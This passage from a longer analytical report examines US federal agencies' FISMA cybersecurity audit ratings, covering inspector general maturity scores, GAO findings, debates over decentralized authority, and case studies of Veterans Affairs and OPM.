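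A high rate doesn't prove good security, because an agency can reach 100% by readily accepting its weaknesses as well as by fixing them. Inspectors general judged 15 of the 23 agencies' security programs ineffective that year. The agency at 54% might have had a backlog of paperwork, or its officials might have refused to approve systems that kept running anyway. Only 318 systems, about 5%, had gone through a red-team exercise, in which testers imitate attackers, although 13 of the 23 agencies had a red team. The baselines don't require such an exercise for every system, so a system could be authorized without anyone having tried to break in.

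The same figures allow a rough comparison between a rule that agencies cannot adapt and safeguards that they have to build. Every system needs an authorization, and 95% had one. Agencies used multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password, on 85% of systems, encrypted stored data on 79%, and had tested an incident response plan for 76%. The difficulty of the work probably explains more of the gap than agencies' discretion over the safeguards does. Signing an authorization is easier than rebuilding an old database, and a 2021 executive order had already told agencies to adopt multifactor authentication and encryption as far as the law allowed.

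## What two decades of security audits found

Auditors have changed what they measure several times since 2002, so their results do not form a single trend. The longest comparable series is the ratings that inspectors general (IGs) have given on a five-level scale since 2017. Each year from 2017 to 2022, at least 15 of the 23 large civilian agencies fell short on that scale, while most small agencies passed.

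### From compliance questions to maturity levels

The 2002 act required IGs to determine whether their agencies complied with the law and related policies. The *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024), from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), says that IGs mostly answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agency had given its staff security awareness training. A "yes" could mean a thorough course or a few slides, so the answers were little help in judging whether the training worked. In the same period, the House Government Reform Committee converted agencies' results into letter grades and gave the whole government a D+ for 2005. Good results from those years deserve as much suspicion as bad ones, as Interior's doubtful 83% figure for 2004 shows.

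The 2014 act required IGs to assess whether security programs were effective as well as compliant. CIGIE worked with OMB, DHS and NIST on a new scale. In 2015 IGs used it only for continuous monitoring, an agency's ongoing watch for vulnerabilities and threats. They added incident response in 2016 and everything else in 2017.

The scale measures maturity, meaning how well an agency has established and manages a practice. Take the installation of security updates:

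| Level | What an IG might find |
|---|---|
| 1, ad hoc | Staff install updates when a problem comes up |
| 2, defined | The agency has a written procedure but follows it unevenly |
| 3, consistently implemented | Staff follow the procedure across the agency |
| 4, managed and measurable | The agency also tracks how many serious flaws stay open too long, and changes the procedure if the number is high |
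| 5, optimized | The agency automates much of the work and regularly revises it as threats change |

OMB treats level 4 as effective. An agency at level 3 may therefore follow its policies and still be rated "not effective" because it does not measure whether they work. An agency with hardly any written procedures would also get that rating.

Each IG applies the scale to individual questions and combines the results into ratings for five functions. "Identify" covers knowing which systems and risks the agency has, and "protect" covers most of the safeguards. The other three are detecting an attack, responding to it and recovering afterwards. The IG then decides whether the program as a whole is effective.

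Other official ratings were much more favorable over the same years. The White House rated 33 agencies as "managing risk" in fiscal 2017, 62 in 2018 and 72 in 2019, according to PubKGroup's *Government's Annual Cyber Report Shows Improvements Across the Board*. A separate set of scores, based on data from agencies' CIOs, averaged 87 out of 100 at the 23 large civilian agencies in fiscal 2023. OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) reports that 12 agencies scored above 90 that year, up from one the year before. But the number of large agencies that IGs rated effective stayed at eight.

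The chief information officer (CIO) scores and the inspector general (IG) ratings can both be right. CIO scores depend on measures such as how much data an agency encrypts and how many of its devices it scans on time, which an agency can improve quickly by installing a new tool. IGs also want to see that somebody manages the tool, measures the results and acts on them. A jump in the CIO scores therefore can't be counted as further progress in the IG ratings.

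### The ratings since 2019

The table gives how many agencies IGs rated effective. The counts come from OMB. The percentages divide them by the number of agencies CIGIE analysed, which was 24 large agencies, including Defense, and 60 to 62 small ones.

| Fiscal year | Large agencies | Small agencies | All agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| 2020 | 7 (29%) | 45 (73%) | 52 (60%) |
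| 2021 | 5 (21%) | 50 (81%) | 55 (64%) |
| 2022 | 8 (33%) | 43 (72%) | 51 (61%) |
| 2023 | 8 (33%) | 43 (72%) | 51 (61%) |

OMB concluded that large agencies had improved. GAO, using nearly the same numbers, called agencies' implementation of FISMA "mostly ineffective". Both descriptions are accurate, but the improvement is small and partly depends on the starting year. The number of effective programs at large agencies rose by three between 2021 and 2023, but by only one between 2020 and 2023.

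The test also changed in the middle of the rise. IGs assessed 57 metrics in 2021 but only 20 in 2022, after OMB chose a core set for them to check every year. CIGIE notes that this affected the ratings of both large and small agencies. The number of effective programs rose by three among large agencies that year and fell by seven among small ones. Large agencies are unlikely to have suddenly improved their security just as small ones got worse, so the new test probably explains some of both changes.

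GAO lists the scores behind the 2021 and 2022 ratings. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the General Services Administration, the National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) passed in both years. The Departments of Education, Homeland Security and Justice passed in 2022 but not in 2021. Education and Homeland Security each rose a total of four levels across the five functions, a large gain for one year even allowing for the new metrics.

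Scores elsewhere changed little. Ten of the 23 agencies had a higher total in 2022 than in 2021, five had a lower one and eight had the same. Seven of those eight, including Commerce, NASA and the Social Security Administration, had the same score in every function in both years. The average of all 115 scores rose from 3.05 to 3.16.

IGs' reports on individual agencies extend the record beyond 2023. *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), by the agency's Office of Inspector General (OIG), covers fiscal 2025. The OIG rated the agency's security program at level 4 overall and on 19 of 25 metrics, but found weaknesses in preventing data loss, managing suppliers' risks and training staff for specific roles. The program was also at level 4 in fiscal 2024, when the OIG gave that rating to 30 of 37 metrics. In 2022 it was at level 3 in all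 five functions, so this looks like real improvement, although the OIG already called the program effective then.

NASA reached level 3 in fiscal 2025, which NASA OIG's *Evaluation of NASA’s Information Security Program* (2025) judged too low to be effective. The Small Business Administration did worse. FedScoop reports that it fell short in nine of ten domains, the subject areas IGs use to group their questions, because it did not consistently follow its written policies, but it earned the top level for incident response. USAID OIG's *FISMA* rated USAID's program effective through 14 April 2025, despite some concerns.

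Results from these four agencies suggest that the gap between strong and weak programs did not close after 2023. However, the four are not a representative sample, and IGs used ten domains in fiscal 2025, up from nine the year before.

### Why most agencies pass and most large ones fail

CIGIE found that about 60% of federal agencies had effective programs from 2020 to 2023. GAO's results were much worse because it looked only at large civilian agencies. In an average year, about 29% of large agencies passed, compared with 74% of small ones, which outnumber them by more than two to one.

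The 60% figure is a poor measure of how much of the government is well protected, because it gives a small commission the same weight as the Treasury. Large agencies reported 98% of the security incidents that OMB counted in fiscal 2023 (31,473 of 32,211). They may detect and report incidents more thoroughly than small agencies do, and almost all the incidents were minor. But a ransomware attack on a large department would usually affect far more people than one on a small commission.

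CIGIE suggests that large agencies do worse because they often consist of several bureaus, which makes it harder to apply a practice everywhere. If true, this would be evidence against dispersed authority, but CIGIE did not test it. Large agencies also tend to have more systems, older systems and more determined attackers, which could also explain their worse results.

Small and large agencies' scores were much closer than their pass rates. Averaged across the five functions, small agencies scored 3.2 and large agencies 3.1, and large agencies did better at responding to incidents. Many small agencies probably passed with averages below level 4, which the scoring rules allow. If every small agency that passed had averaged level 4, the rest would have had to average about level 1 for the group to average 3.2.

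In CIGIE's example, the IG of a small agency with simple systems and a narrow mission may decide that reaching level 4 would cost more than it was worth, while a large intelligence agency may insist on level 5. This is a reasonable way to adjust for risk, but it means that small agencies' higher pass rate may be due as much to easier pass marks as to better security. The higher pass rate is therefore weak evidence that agencies without many bureaus manage risk better.

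Two recent audits show how much agencies differ. In September 2026, the IG who covers the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) judged the agency's cybersecurity program ineffective. Six of the seven systems the auditors sampled had critical vulnerabilities that the IRS had not fixed within the required 30 days, according to O'Bannon's *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report* (2026). The IRS had improved in some areas, according to FedScoop's *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says* (2026). A month earlier, Treasury OIG (2026) had reported an outside auditor's finding that the Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council had an effective program. The council has far less to secure than the IRS, so copying its program would teach little about how to protect tax records.

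### Where scores rose and where weaknesses remained

CIGIE found that scores rose in four of the five functions between 2020 and 2023. Across agencies of all sizes, the average score rose by 11.6% for recovering from incidents, 11.0% for detecting them, 3.8% for responding to them and 1.3% for protecting systems. The average score for identifying systems and risks fell by 4.7%.

That fall may be partly due to a harder test. In 2021 IGs began to assess how agencies manage the risks from their suppliers, and most agencies were at an early stage. Their scores for checking the security of outside providers then rose by about 20% in 2022 and 16% in 2023, but remained the lowest of the 20 core metrics. This improvement followed a new central requirement, though agencies started from a low base.

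Eighteen of the 20 core metrics improved between 2021 and 2023. This is the best evidence in the ratings that agencies were getting better, because IGs asked about the same practices each time. The other two covered detecting and analysing incidents, which fell by 6%, and continuing to assess and authorize systems, which barely changed.

The improvement barely changed the pass rate, partly because an agency can rise from level 2 to level 3 and still fail. It also matters which areas improve. CIGIE found that from 2020 to 2022 an IG was about 3.3 times as likely to rate a program effective if its "protect" score was one level higher. Large agencies averaged only 3.1 for protection, compared with 3.6, which rounds up to level 4, for responding to incidents, their strongest area.

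Agencies also kept struggling with the same tasks. Eight of the ten lowest-scoring core metrics in 2021 were still among the lowest ten in 2023. They covered tasks such as controlling administrators' accounts, installing security updates, choosing secure settings and testing plans for keeping services running. The ranking alone does not prove stagnation, because a metric can improve and still rank near the bottom if the others improve too.

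Technical inspections found similar problems. OMB reports that CISA inspected agencies' most important systems 37 times in fiscal 2023 and recorded 349 weaknesses, or 9.4 per inspection, about the same rate as the year before. Poor management of updates had been the most common finding since 2021. Software no longer supported by its maker came second. Ways around login checks, such as weak or reused administrator passwords, came third and had been a regular finding since 2017.

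Unsupported software fits the theory that old systems are to blame, since an agency can't install updates that nobody makes. Reused passwords fit it much less well, because fixing them costs little compared with replacing an old database. Local tailoring doesn't explain them well either, since no agency's mission calls for reused passwords, and reusing one doesn't adapt a safeguard to the agency's circumstances.

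Other differences in the 2022 figures are also hard to explain by agencies' missions. Fourteen large agencies told GAO that they recorded security events for all their critical software, while two kept no such records. Agencies took an average of 20 days to resolve an incident, but two averaged 131 and 168 days. Some incidents are harder to resolve than others, and a single bad case could distort an agency's average. But an agency that keeps no security records for its critical software would struggle to work out what an intruder had done, whatever its mission.

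### What inspectors general blamed

GAO asked the inspectors general of all 24 large agencies, including Defense, how much five common problems contributed to ineffective security programs. A few answered that a question did not apply.

| Problem | Significant factor | Somewhat a factor | Total naming it | Not a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management accountability | 7 | 14 | 21 | 2 |
| Resources | 4 | 15 | 19 | 3 |
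| Workforce | 4 | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| Unclear roles | 3 | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| Federated structure | 4 | 5 | 9 | 13 |

Accountability problems arose when officials did not carry out their security duties and when managers did not check that the agency applied its policies consistently. Some IGs mentioned high turnover among leaders. A new CIO may inherit a plan to fix a weakness, postpone its deadline and leave before the new date arrives.

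The usual complaint about resources was that IT budgets were too small to pay for the tools that policy required. This only partly supports the old description of FISMA as an unfunded mandate, because 15 of the 19 IGs who named resources called them "somewhat" of a factor. IGs also said that agencies struggled to recruit and keep people with the right skills.

Inspectors general who cited a federated structure reported that some bureaus did not share information about their systems with the department, and that the department could not fully assess those systems. The CIO of such a department may approve a security program without knowing what it covers.

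GAO also looked for causes in the 2022 audit reports on the 23 civilian agencies. The two most common were gaps in standards (the agency's own policies or procedures were unclear, outdated or missing) and gaps in quality control (the agency had no complete process for making sure staff met the requirements). Less common causes were a lack of staff or money and managers' decisions not to fix a weakness.

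Gaps in standards arise partly because each agency has to turn NIST's common catalog of controls into procedures that its own staff can follow. Some agencies never finish, or let the procedures go out of date. A shared template could save them some of that work. It would help much less with quality control, because an agency that doesn't check whether staff follow its current procedures is unlikely to start checking when it adopts shared ones.

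### Whether the answers support blaming decentralization

Thirteen of the 24 inspectors general said that a federated structure was not a factor. The number who blamed management accountability was more than twice the number who blamed structure.

But only IGs whose agencies have self-governing bureaus had reason to name this problem. The share of them who did depends on how many agencies count as federated. If only the 15 cabinet departments do, and all nine complaints came from them, the share is 60%. The IGs who blamed the structure were also more likely to call the problem significant (four of nine) than those who named resources (four of 19).

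The five problems also overlap. FISMA seems to allow a department's CIO and a bureau chief to both claim authority over the same system, and an IG might reasonably report the result as unclear roles, weak accountability or a federated structure. Some of the 21 complaints about accountability may therefore actually be about dispersed authority. Others clearly are not, since centralized organizations have leadership turnover too.

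If a federated structure weakens security, cabinet departments should score lower than other agencies, because they usually contain more self-governing bureaus. None of the 14 civilian departments had an effective program in 2021 and three did in 2022, while five of the other nine large agencies did in both years. The departments' average score for the five functions rose from 2.9 to 3.0, and the other agencies' average stayed at about 3.3 or 3.4. These results fit the prediction, but size and complexity could also explain the difference.

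Some agencies do not fit the pattern. Homeland Security and Justice have powerful bureaus, but both passed in 2022. The Office of Personnel Management and the Small Business Administration are much smaller and failed in both years. A federated structure may make a good program harder to run, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for failure.

Justice's officials credited closer coordination. They told GAO that the department's CIO office met its components every week to discuss unfixed weaknesses, and used a dashboard with live data on their systems. This addresses the problem of bureaus keeping information to themselves, and leaves them in charge of their own systems. The Department of Energy also set up a quarterly summit of its technology and security chiefs, an executive council and several working groups. Energy's program still failed in both years, so meetings were evidently not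 enough there. GAO chose these departments partly because they already had fairly good scores, and it did not check whether weaker agencies held fewer meetings.

A more basic limitation is that the survey can't settle whether agencies would have done better under stricter common rules. None of the five problems concerned the overall freedom that OMB and NIST leave to agencies, so an IG who thought agencies had too much freedom had no obvious way to say so.

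Requirements that leave agencies little choice offer a more direct test. OMB told agencies to complete inventories of their networked devices, such as building controls and laboratory equipment, by September 2024. GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Ensure Agencies Secure Their Networked Devices* (2026) checked 22 large civilian agencies two years after that deadline. It found that 15 had an inventory, 11 were keeping theirs up to date, 10 had recorded all the required details, and only 7 had done all three.

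Agencies could not use tailoring to avoid listing their devices, yet most still failed to meet the rule in full. They blamed technical difficulties, limited resources and competing priorities, much as IGs had when explaining weak security programs. A common rule evidently does not remove those obstacles. OMB had also not followed up its own rule with updated guidance for fiscal 2026. GAO argued that without it, agencies had no clear reason to put the inventories ahead of other work and no timetable for finishing them.

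Agencies have had similar trouble with more elaborate common requirements. In November 2026, GAO published an audit of their move to "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks users and devices at every interaction instead of trusting whatever is already inside. GAO's *Information Security* lists 40 open recommendations from that audit. In several, GAO asks departments for basic planning documents. Commerce, for example, still had to record who was responsible for its zero trust work and how mature its most important systems were on CISA's common scale.

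## How far the audit ratings can be trusted and compared

Inspectors general have given opposite ratings to agencies with identical scores. They use judgement at several points between scoring a single practice and rating a whole program "effective" or "not effective". Some of the differences between agencies' ratings may therefore come from who did the audit, which would make the ratings weaker evidence about local choice.

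### From individual scores to an overall rating

IGs combine their metric scores into ratings for domains, then functions, then the whole program. According to CIGIE, they traditionally used the most frequent score at each step. Since 2023 they have used averages instead. A domain with three metrics at level 2 and four at level 4 would have been rated level 4 under the old method, but its average is about 3.1.

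The old method could also exaggerate small changes. If one of the four stronger metrics fell to level 2, the domain would drop from level 4 to level 2, while the average would fall only from 3.1 to 2.9. OMB and CIGIE switched to averages because these had matched IGs' own judgements more closely in earlier years. A change in a domain or function rating between 2022 and 2023 may therefore result from the new method. The switch did not affect scores for individual metrics.

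OMB used to recommend a majority rule for the overall rating, under which a program counted as effective if at least three of its five functions reached level 4. A program with three functions at level 4 and two at level 1 would pass with an average of 2.8, while one with two at level 4 and three at level 3 would fail with an average of 3.4.

CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), which sets out OMB's guidance, gives the example of a program with three functions at level 4 and two at level 3, for an average of 3.6. The majority rule would have passed it, but the new guidance leaves the result to the IG, because IGs do not automatically round averages up or down.

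Rounding could change many agencies' ratings. In the fiscal 2022 scores that GAO published, seven large civilian agencies met the majority rule. The General Services Administration (GSA) averaged 4.8 across the five functions, and the other six each averaged exactly 3.8. Only GSA would have passed a strict cut-off of 4.0, but all seven would have passed if averages were rounded to the nearest level. The number of large agencies with an effective rating stayed at eight in 2023, so IGs probably did not treat 4.0 as a strict cut-off.

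The average is also just one part of the evidence for a rating. IGs calculate one average for the core metrics and another for the supplemental ones, which they check less often. OMB wants them to focus on the core metrics but also consider penetration tests, reported incidents and progress on earlier recommendations. In CIGIE's example, a program averages 3.4 on the core metrics and 3.7 on the supplemental ones, and the IG may call it effective if the agency has made progress in fixing old weaknesses.

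OMB and CIGIE tested another formula in 2025 without changing any ratings. It gives eight "foundational" metrics, such as keeping an accurate list of systems, twice the combined weight of the other 16 core metrics. The reasoning is that an agency can't properly monitor systems it doesn't know it has. An agency that averaged 3 on the foundational metrics and 4 on the rest would score 3.7 if all 24 counted equally, but 3.3 under the pilot formula.

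### When IGs depart from level 4

An inspector general (IG) may rate a program effective even though it is below level 4 if the agency's mission, resources and risks justify it. GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance* (2022) found that three IGs had done this for large civilian agencies in fiscal 2020, each for a different reason.

The Department of Energy reached level 4 in only one function, but its IG based the rating on all of that year's reviews and had found no systemic problems in them. DHS's IG wrote that the department had reached level 4 in three functions, although the published scores showed only two. An official explained that the IG had based the overall rating on the raw metric scores, not the published ones. EPA's IG considered level 3 effective and did not test for anything higher.

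EPA may therefore have scored level 3 because its IG tested no higher. The same score from an IG who did test for level 4 would mean that the agency had not reached it. Part of EPA's later rise to level 4 could also have come from its IG starting to test for the higher levels.

The table compares EPA with agencies that scored at least as well on every function, and adds the case of Energy.

| Agency | Fiscal year | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover | IG's rating |
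|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 2020, 2021 and 2022 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Effective |
| Education | 2021 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Not effective |
| Energy | 2020 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Effective |
| Energy | 2021 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
| Treasury | 2020 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
| Treasury | 2022 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
| Interior | 2022 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Not effective |

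The Energy Department's rating went from effective to not effective without a change in any of its function scores. In 2021, EPA was rated effective, but six agencies that scored at least as high on every function were rated not effective.

Applying the majority rule to the published scores removes the effect of this discretion:

| Fiscal year | Rated effective by IGs | Effective under the majority rule |
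|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 | 5 | 4 |
| 2022 | 8 | 7 |

The apparent decline in 2021 disappears, because the same four agencies met the rule in both years. The rise of three in 2022 remains, although IGs assessed far fewer metrics that year. Among large civilian agencies, every departure from the rule in these three years was a pass for an agency that had not met it.

IGs can also use other evidence against an agency. For example, FHFA OIG's *Audit of the Federal Housing Finance Agency's Information Security Programs and Practices* (2026) covers a housing finance regulator that is not among the 24 large agencies. The auditors considered the agency's average scores together with its open recommendations and weaknesses from other audits, including a penetration test still under way. They concluded that the agency complied with FISMA but rated its program level 2, which is not effective.

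A score can also change because the IG assesses a different part of the agency. Between 2019 and 2020, DHS rose from level 1 to level 4 in two functions and to level 3 in a third. The IG had marked DHS down in 2019 after the department let the Coast Guard report its security to the Department of Defense instead. In 2020 the IG left the Coast Guard out of the assessment, so the problems with its reporting no longer counted. That same year, a single vacancy, for manager of contingency planning, lowered DHS's rating for recovering from incidents by two levels, to level 1.

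### GAO's proposals and OMB's refusal

GAO objected mainly to the lack of guidance on how IGs should use their discretion. IGs at nine of the 16 large civilian agencies that failed in 2020 said they had followed OMB's recommended threshold, while other IGs chose not to follow it. GAO asked OMB to specify when IGs should use the recommended method and when they should use another.

OMB wanted IGs to keep their flexibility. It also argued that more detailed instructions would add needless complexity and could limit IGs' independence by prescribing when they may adapt the standard. Officials on CIGIE's technology committee feared that a list of permitted exceptions would push IGs towards checking compliance instead of risk. GAO answered that clearer instructions need not reduce IGs' flexibility.

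This is the same disagreement as over agencies' security controls, except that here the auditors do the tailoring. EPA's IG may have had a good reason to accept level 3. But readers who see only the ratings can't tell whether the IG made a considered judgement about EPA's risks or ran a less demanding audit.

GAO also wanted a more precise overall scale. In 2020 the Departments of Justice, Labor and the Interior each needed only one more function at level 4 to meet the majority rule. The Office of Personnel Management had one function at level 1 and two at level 2. All four received the same "not effective" rating. A scale with intermediate grades would have shown Congress which of them needed the most help.

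OMB refused to add more grades, saying that they would not improve clarity and that its existing criteria were sufficient. Its director refused again in a December 2023 letter to GAO, arguing that the scale already allowed for plenty of context. GAO pointed out that it had asked OMB to change only the choice between two overall ratings, not the five maturity levels.

Most of the IG officials who answered GAO's questions through CIGIE's committee supported intermediate grades, as did officials at CISA. A Labor official proposed lowering the threshold for "effective" to level 3. Most of the IG officials opposed this, and some warned that agencies might lose their incentive to automate and measure their work.

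OMB has since asked IGs for more explanation. In the 2025 guidance, CISA requires them to comment on any metric below level 4 and tells them to explain their overall ratings. These comments should help careful readers understand a single rating, but IGs can still apply different thresholds.

### Doubts about the metrics

Agreement between IGs would not help much if the metrics measured the wrong things. For its 2024 report, GAO asked the 24 large agencies' information offices and their IGs about the metrics. Twelve of the 24 offices and 10 of 23 IGs said the metrics did not always accurately measure whether a program was effective. The remaining IG, at GSA, could not answer because a contractor does the audit.

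Fifteen offices and nine IGs wanted the metrics to focus more on risk and less on compliance. For example, a Social Security Administration official had told GAO for its 2022 report that an agency fails to comply if one employee has not finished security training, and may have to spend money on that before dealing with a more dangerous weakness. The IGs' view is harder to dismiss than the agencies', because agencies have an interest in easier tests.

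One office used a hypothetical agency with ten systems to show how a correct figure can mislead. Nine of the systems are single servers that encrypt their stored data, while the tenth has 100,000 devices and encrypts nothing. The agency can report that it encrypts data on 90% of its systems, although it does so on fewer than 0.01% of its devices. In 2022, large civilian agencies reported that 79% of their systems had encrypted data, and that figure has the same weakness. Chief information officers report these figures separately from the IG ratings, but IGs may use them as evidence.

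Eleven offices and 10 IGs wanted the metrics to account for an agency's size. Some officials said small agencies get more thorough audits because they have few divisions, while IGs at large agencies focus on policies and do limited testing in each division. If so, that is a reason to trust small agencies' high pass rate, which otherwise looks partly like the result of easier pass marks.

OMB warned that separate metrics for large and small agencies would make results harder to compare. It also said that substantially changing all the metrics every year would leave it unable to measure progress. The metrics have still changed a good deal. They were cut to 20 in 2022, and IGs then assessed 40 in 2023 and 25 in 2025. FHFA OIG notes that IGs used the 2025 set again in 2026. Changes in ratings between those two years should therefore be easier to interpret.

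### Whether the ratings track security

CIGIE's regression shows that overall ratings are not arbitrary. In 2021 and 2022, apart from the effect of the "protect" score, a program was about 3.5 times as likely to be rated effective if its "detect" score was one level higher. Regressions of this type usually compare odds. If this one does, an extra level would raise a 30% chance of an effective rating to about 60%.

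But the same IG gives an agency both its function scores and its overall rating, so the regression shows only that the two agree, as they should. It doesn't show that highly rated agencies suffer fewer breaches. It also doesn't prove that IGs consider protection and detection the most important functions. Fifteen of the 23 large civilian agencies reached level 4 or 5 for responding to incidents in 2022, so that score did little to separate agencies that passed from those that failed.

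Testing the ratings against real security would require a reliable measure of harm, and incident counts are a poor one. According to GAO, civilian agencies reported 35,277 incidents in 2017 and 30,659 in 2022, a fall of 13%. Either better security or worse detection could produce that fall. An agency that installs good monitoring may also report more incidents because it notices more of them.

Agencies also keep poor records of what causes incidents. "Other/unknown" was the most common category in 2022, and GAO found that Defense had left out the method of attack in 68% of its reports. These gaps make it hard to tell which safeguards failed, though they don't prove that agencies fail to count incidents.

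Serious incidents are harder to overlook. GAO listed three major ones from fiscal 2022 and three notable ones from 2023. Together, these affected seven of the 14 civilian departments. IGs had rated only three of the 14 effective in 2022, and two of those three, Education and Justice, had a listed incident, compared with five of the 11 others.

Six incidents are far too few to show that the ratings are useless. Attackers choose their targets, and some of the flaws were outside the departments' direct control. Education's breach came through a vendor-run website, and the intruders at State and Commerce exploited a flaw in Microsoft's email service. Still, nothing in these cases suggests that an "effective" rating protected a department. A rating is better evidence of how well an agency manages its security than of how likely it is to suffer a breach.

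### Records that auditors could not see

Auditors also depend on agencies to provide records. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes GAO's review of data access at six agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. GAO could not establish the full extent of DOGE's access to the agencies' systems or whether security rules had been followed. Two of the agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate.

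Missing records can mean different things. At the Federal Housing Finance Agency, auditors asked for the yearly security assessments of four systems and found no current assessment for three. Management replied that its continuous monitoring served the purpose, but the auditors recorded a weakness because the agency's own policy required the assessments. In the DOGE review, GAO could not tell whether the agencies had followed the rules, broken them or failed to keep adequate records.

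The DOGE review shows that the lack of a finding against an agency is weak evidence of good security unless the auditor had full access. An agency with something to hide has more reason to refuse access, so auditors can't assume that the agencies they couldn't examine resemble the rest. The review was separate from the yearly IG ratings, however, and doesn't show that agencies routinely withhold records from their IGs.

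### What the ratings can still support

Most large agencies fall short of OMB's standard whether they are judged by the IGs' ratings or by the majority rule, which would have passed even fewer. But this finding depends on where OMB set the threshold. If three functions at level 3 had been enough, 18 of the 23 large civilian agencies would have passed in 2022, instead of seven. The scores therefore support the claim that most large agencies do not adequately measure and manage their security practices, but not that most lack basic practices.

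The evidence also still points to modest improvement, mainly because scores rose on 18 of the 20 core metrics between 2021 and 2023. Neither the switch to averages nor an IG's choice of overall threshold affects those scores. IGs may have become more generous over time, but that would explain the pattern only if they did so on most of the metrics and not on the two that didn't rise.

Rankings of agencies near the threshold are not reliable, but large and persistent gaps are more credible. From 2020 to 2022, GSA's total across the five functions rose from 20 to 24, while the Department of Veterans Affairs had the same five scores every year, for a total of 12. Differences between IGs could explain part of a gap that size, but probably not all of it.

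Cabinet departments do worse than other large agencies even without EPA's generous ratings. Under the majority rule, three of the 14 civilian departments and four of the nine other agencies passed in 2022. The reason for the gap is still uncertain.

Specific technical findings are the most reliable part of the record. An auditor who finds a reused administrator password or a server without a critical update doesn't have to decide whether level 3 is good enough. Such findings cover only the systems that auditors inspect, but an agency can check them, fix the problems and show that it has done so.

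## Whether agencies learned from experience

Agencies have fixed many of the individual weaknesses that auditors found, but similar weaknesses often come back. Agencies also show little sign of adopting methods that worked elsewhere. These findings matter because, in the two-agency model, the case for local choice becomes much stronger if agencies' errors shrink over time.

An agency has learned from experience if it fixes a weakness and the weakness stays fixed. Suppose auditors find ten former employees with working accounts. The agency can close the accounts in an afternoon, but unless the personnel office starts telling the IT office when people leave, the auditors may find ten more next year. A closed recommendation is therefore weaker evidence of learning than a later audit in which auditors test different systems and do not find the problem.

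Learning between agencies takes more steps than learning within one. One agency has to try a practice and see that it works, and another has to hear about it, adopt it and get a similar result. Audits rarely capture this, because each inspector general looks at one agency and has no particular reason to record where that agency got an idea.

### Veterans Affairs: mostly repeat findings

VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) contains 19 recommendations, of which 17 repeat or modify recommendations from the year before and two are new. VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) shows that the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hired the same accounting firm for both years, so a change of auditor can't explain the result.

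The auditors closed six of the previous year's 23 recommendations to VA because they no longer found the problems, which included breaches of the department's password policy. If they kept closing six recommendations a year and adding two, clearing the list would take about five years.

Even that may be optimistic. Two of the closed recommendations concerned action plans for known weaknesses, but VA OIG (2026) found in a separate inspection that staff had not written the required plans for serious vulnerabilities they had failed to fix on time. The two teams may have looked at different systems. In the covering memorandum, the inspector general attributes the six closures to VA's improved monitoring of contractors' systems and detection of unauthorized scans, but none of the six recommendations concerns either subject.

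The auditors suggested that new devices could be bringing back some flaws that VA had already fixed elsewhere. VA sets up new devices from a standard copy of the software, and it may be removing flaws from existing devices faster than it updates that copy.

The auditors also blamed VA's structure, writing that there was "no single point of accountability within its highly decentralized computer environment". At some medical centers and data centers, several VA organizations shared a network, and nobody had clearly established who owned some of the devices. Some equipment outside the central IT office's control had significant vulnerabilities that weakened security for the whole site. This is more direct evidence against dispersed authority than the lower scores of cabinet departments, because the auditors traced particular weaknesses to unclear ownership. But VA also runs obsolete systems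 and medical devices that their makers no longer support, and a stronger central office would not make those easy to update.

VA rejected all 19 recommendations. It said that it had already carried out or begun many of the actions, and that some recommendations did not reflect the current state of its program. The auditors also wanted independent assessors to evaluate security controls before officials authorized a system. VA replied that NIST does not require an independent evaluation of every control and lets agencies focus on the greatest risks.

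The auditors agreed with VA about tailoring but said that this didn't address their concern. People who supported a system were assessing it themselves, and the independent team had the resources to assess only a small share of the systems up for authorization each year. VA could have sent that team to the riskiest systems first, but it gave the auditors no evidence that it had, so outsiders couldn't tell a risk-based choice from a shortage of assessors.

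VA also complained that the audit captured only one point in time. The auditors finished their work in October 2025, nine months before the report came out, and some of the tools VA cited were not yet in use during the audit. According to FedScoop's *VA fails watchdog FISMA audit on IT security, but agency disagrees*, the department said it had cut the number of action plans more than a year old by 93%. That would be a large improvement if VA fixed the underlying weaknesses, but an agency can also shorten such a list by closing plans too readily.

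The snapshot argument is weaker for tasks that VA must do every year, because later improvements don't change whether VA did them in a given year. According to records for fiscal 2025, VA had not completed annual contingency tests for 43% of systems. These tests check whether staff can restore a system after a disruption. Of the high-impact systems, 45% had not had the annual exercise they needed.

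Other recent reviews of VA are mixed. TechTarget reports that GAO found better protection of health information in 2026 but little progress over the past year on GAO's priority recommendations. VA also lacked a permanent chief information officer, and the deputy secretary was doing the job when VA responded to GAO. FedScoop reports that GAO partly blamed this vacancy for problems in how VA manages its software.

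### The Office of Personnel Management: a breach and a partial recovery

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) disclosed that intruders had stolen background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people. Its inspector general had been reporting serious weaknesses in OPM's security management since fiscal 2007. In the fiscal 2014 audit, the inspector general found 11 systems running without a valid authorization and urged the director to consider shutting such systems down. None of OPM's 47 major applications required staff to log in with a government smart card. The intruders had already copied the background files when that audit came out in November 2014, so OPM could have prevented the theft only by acting on the earlier warnings.

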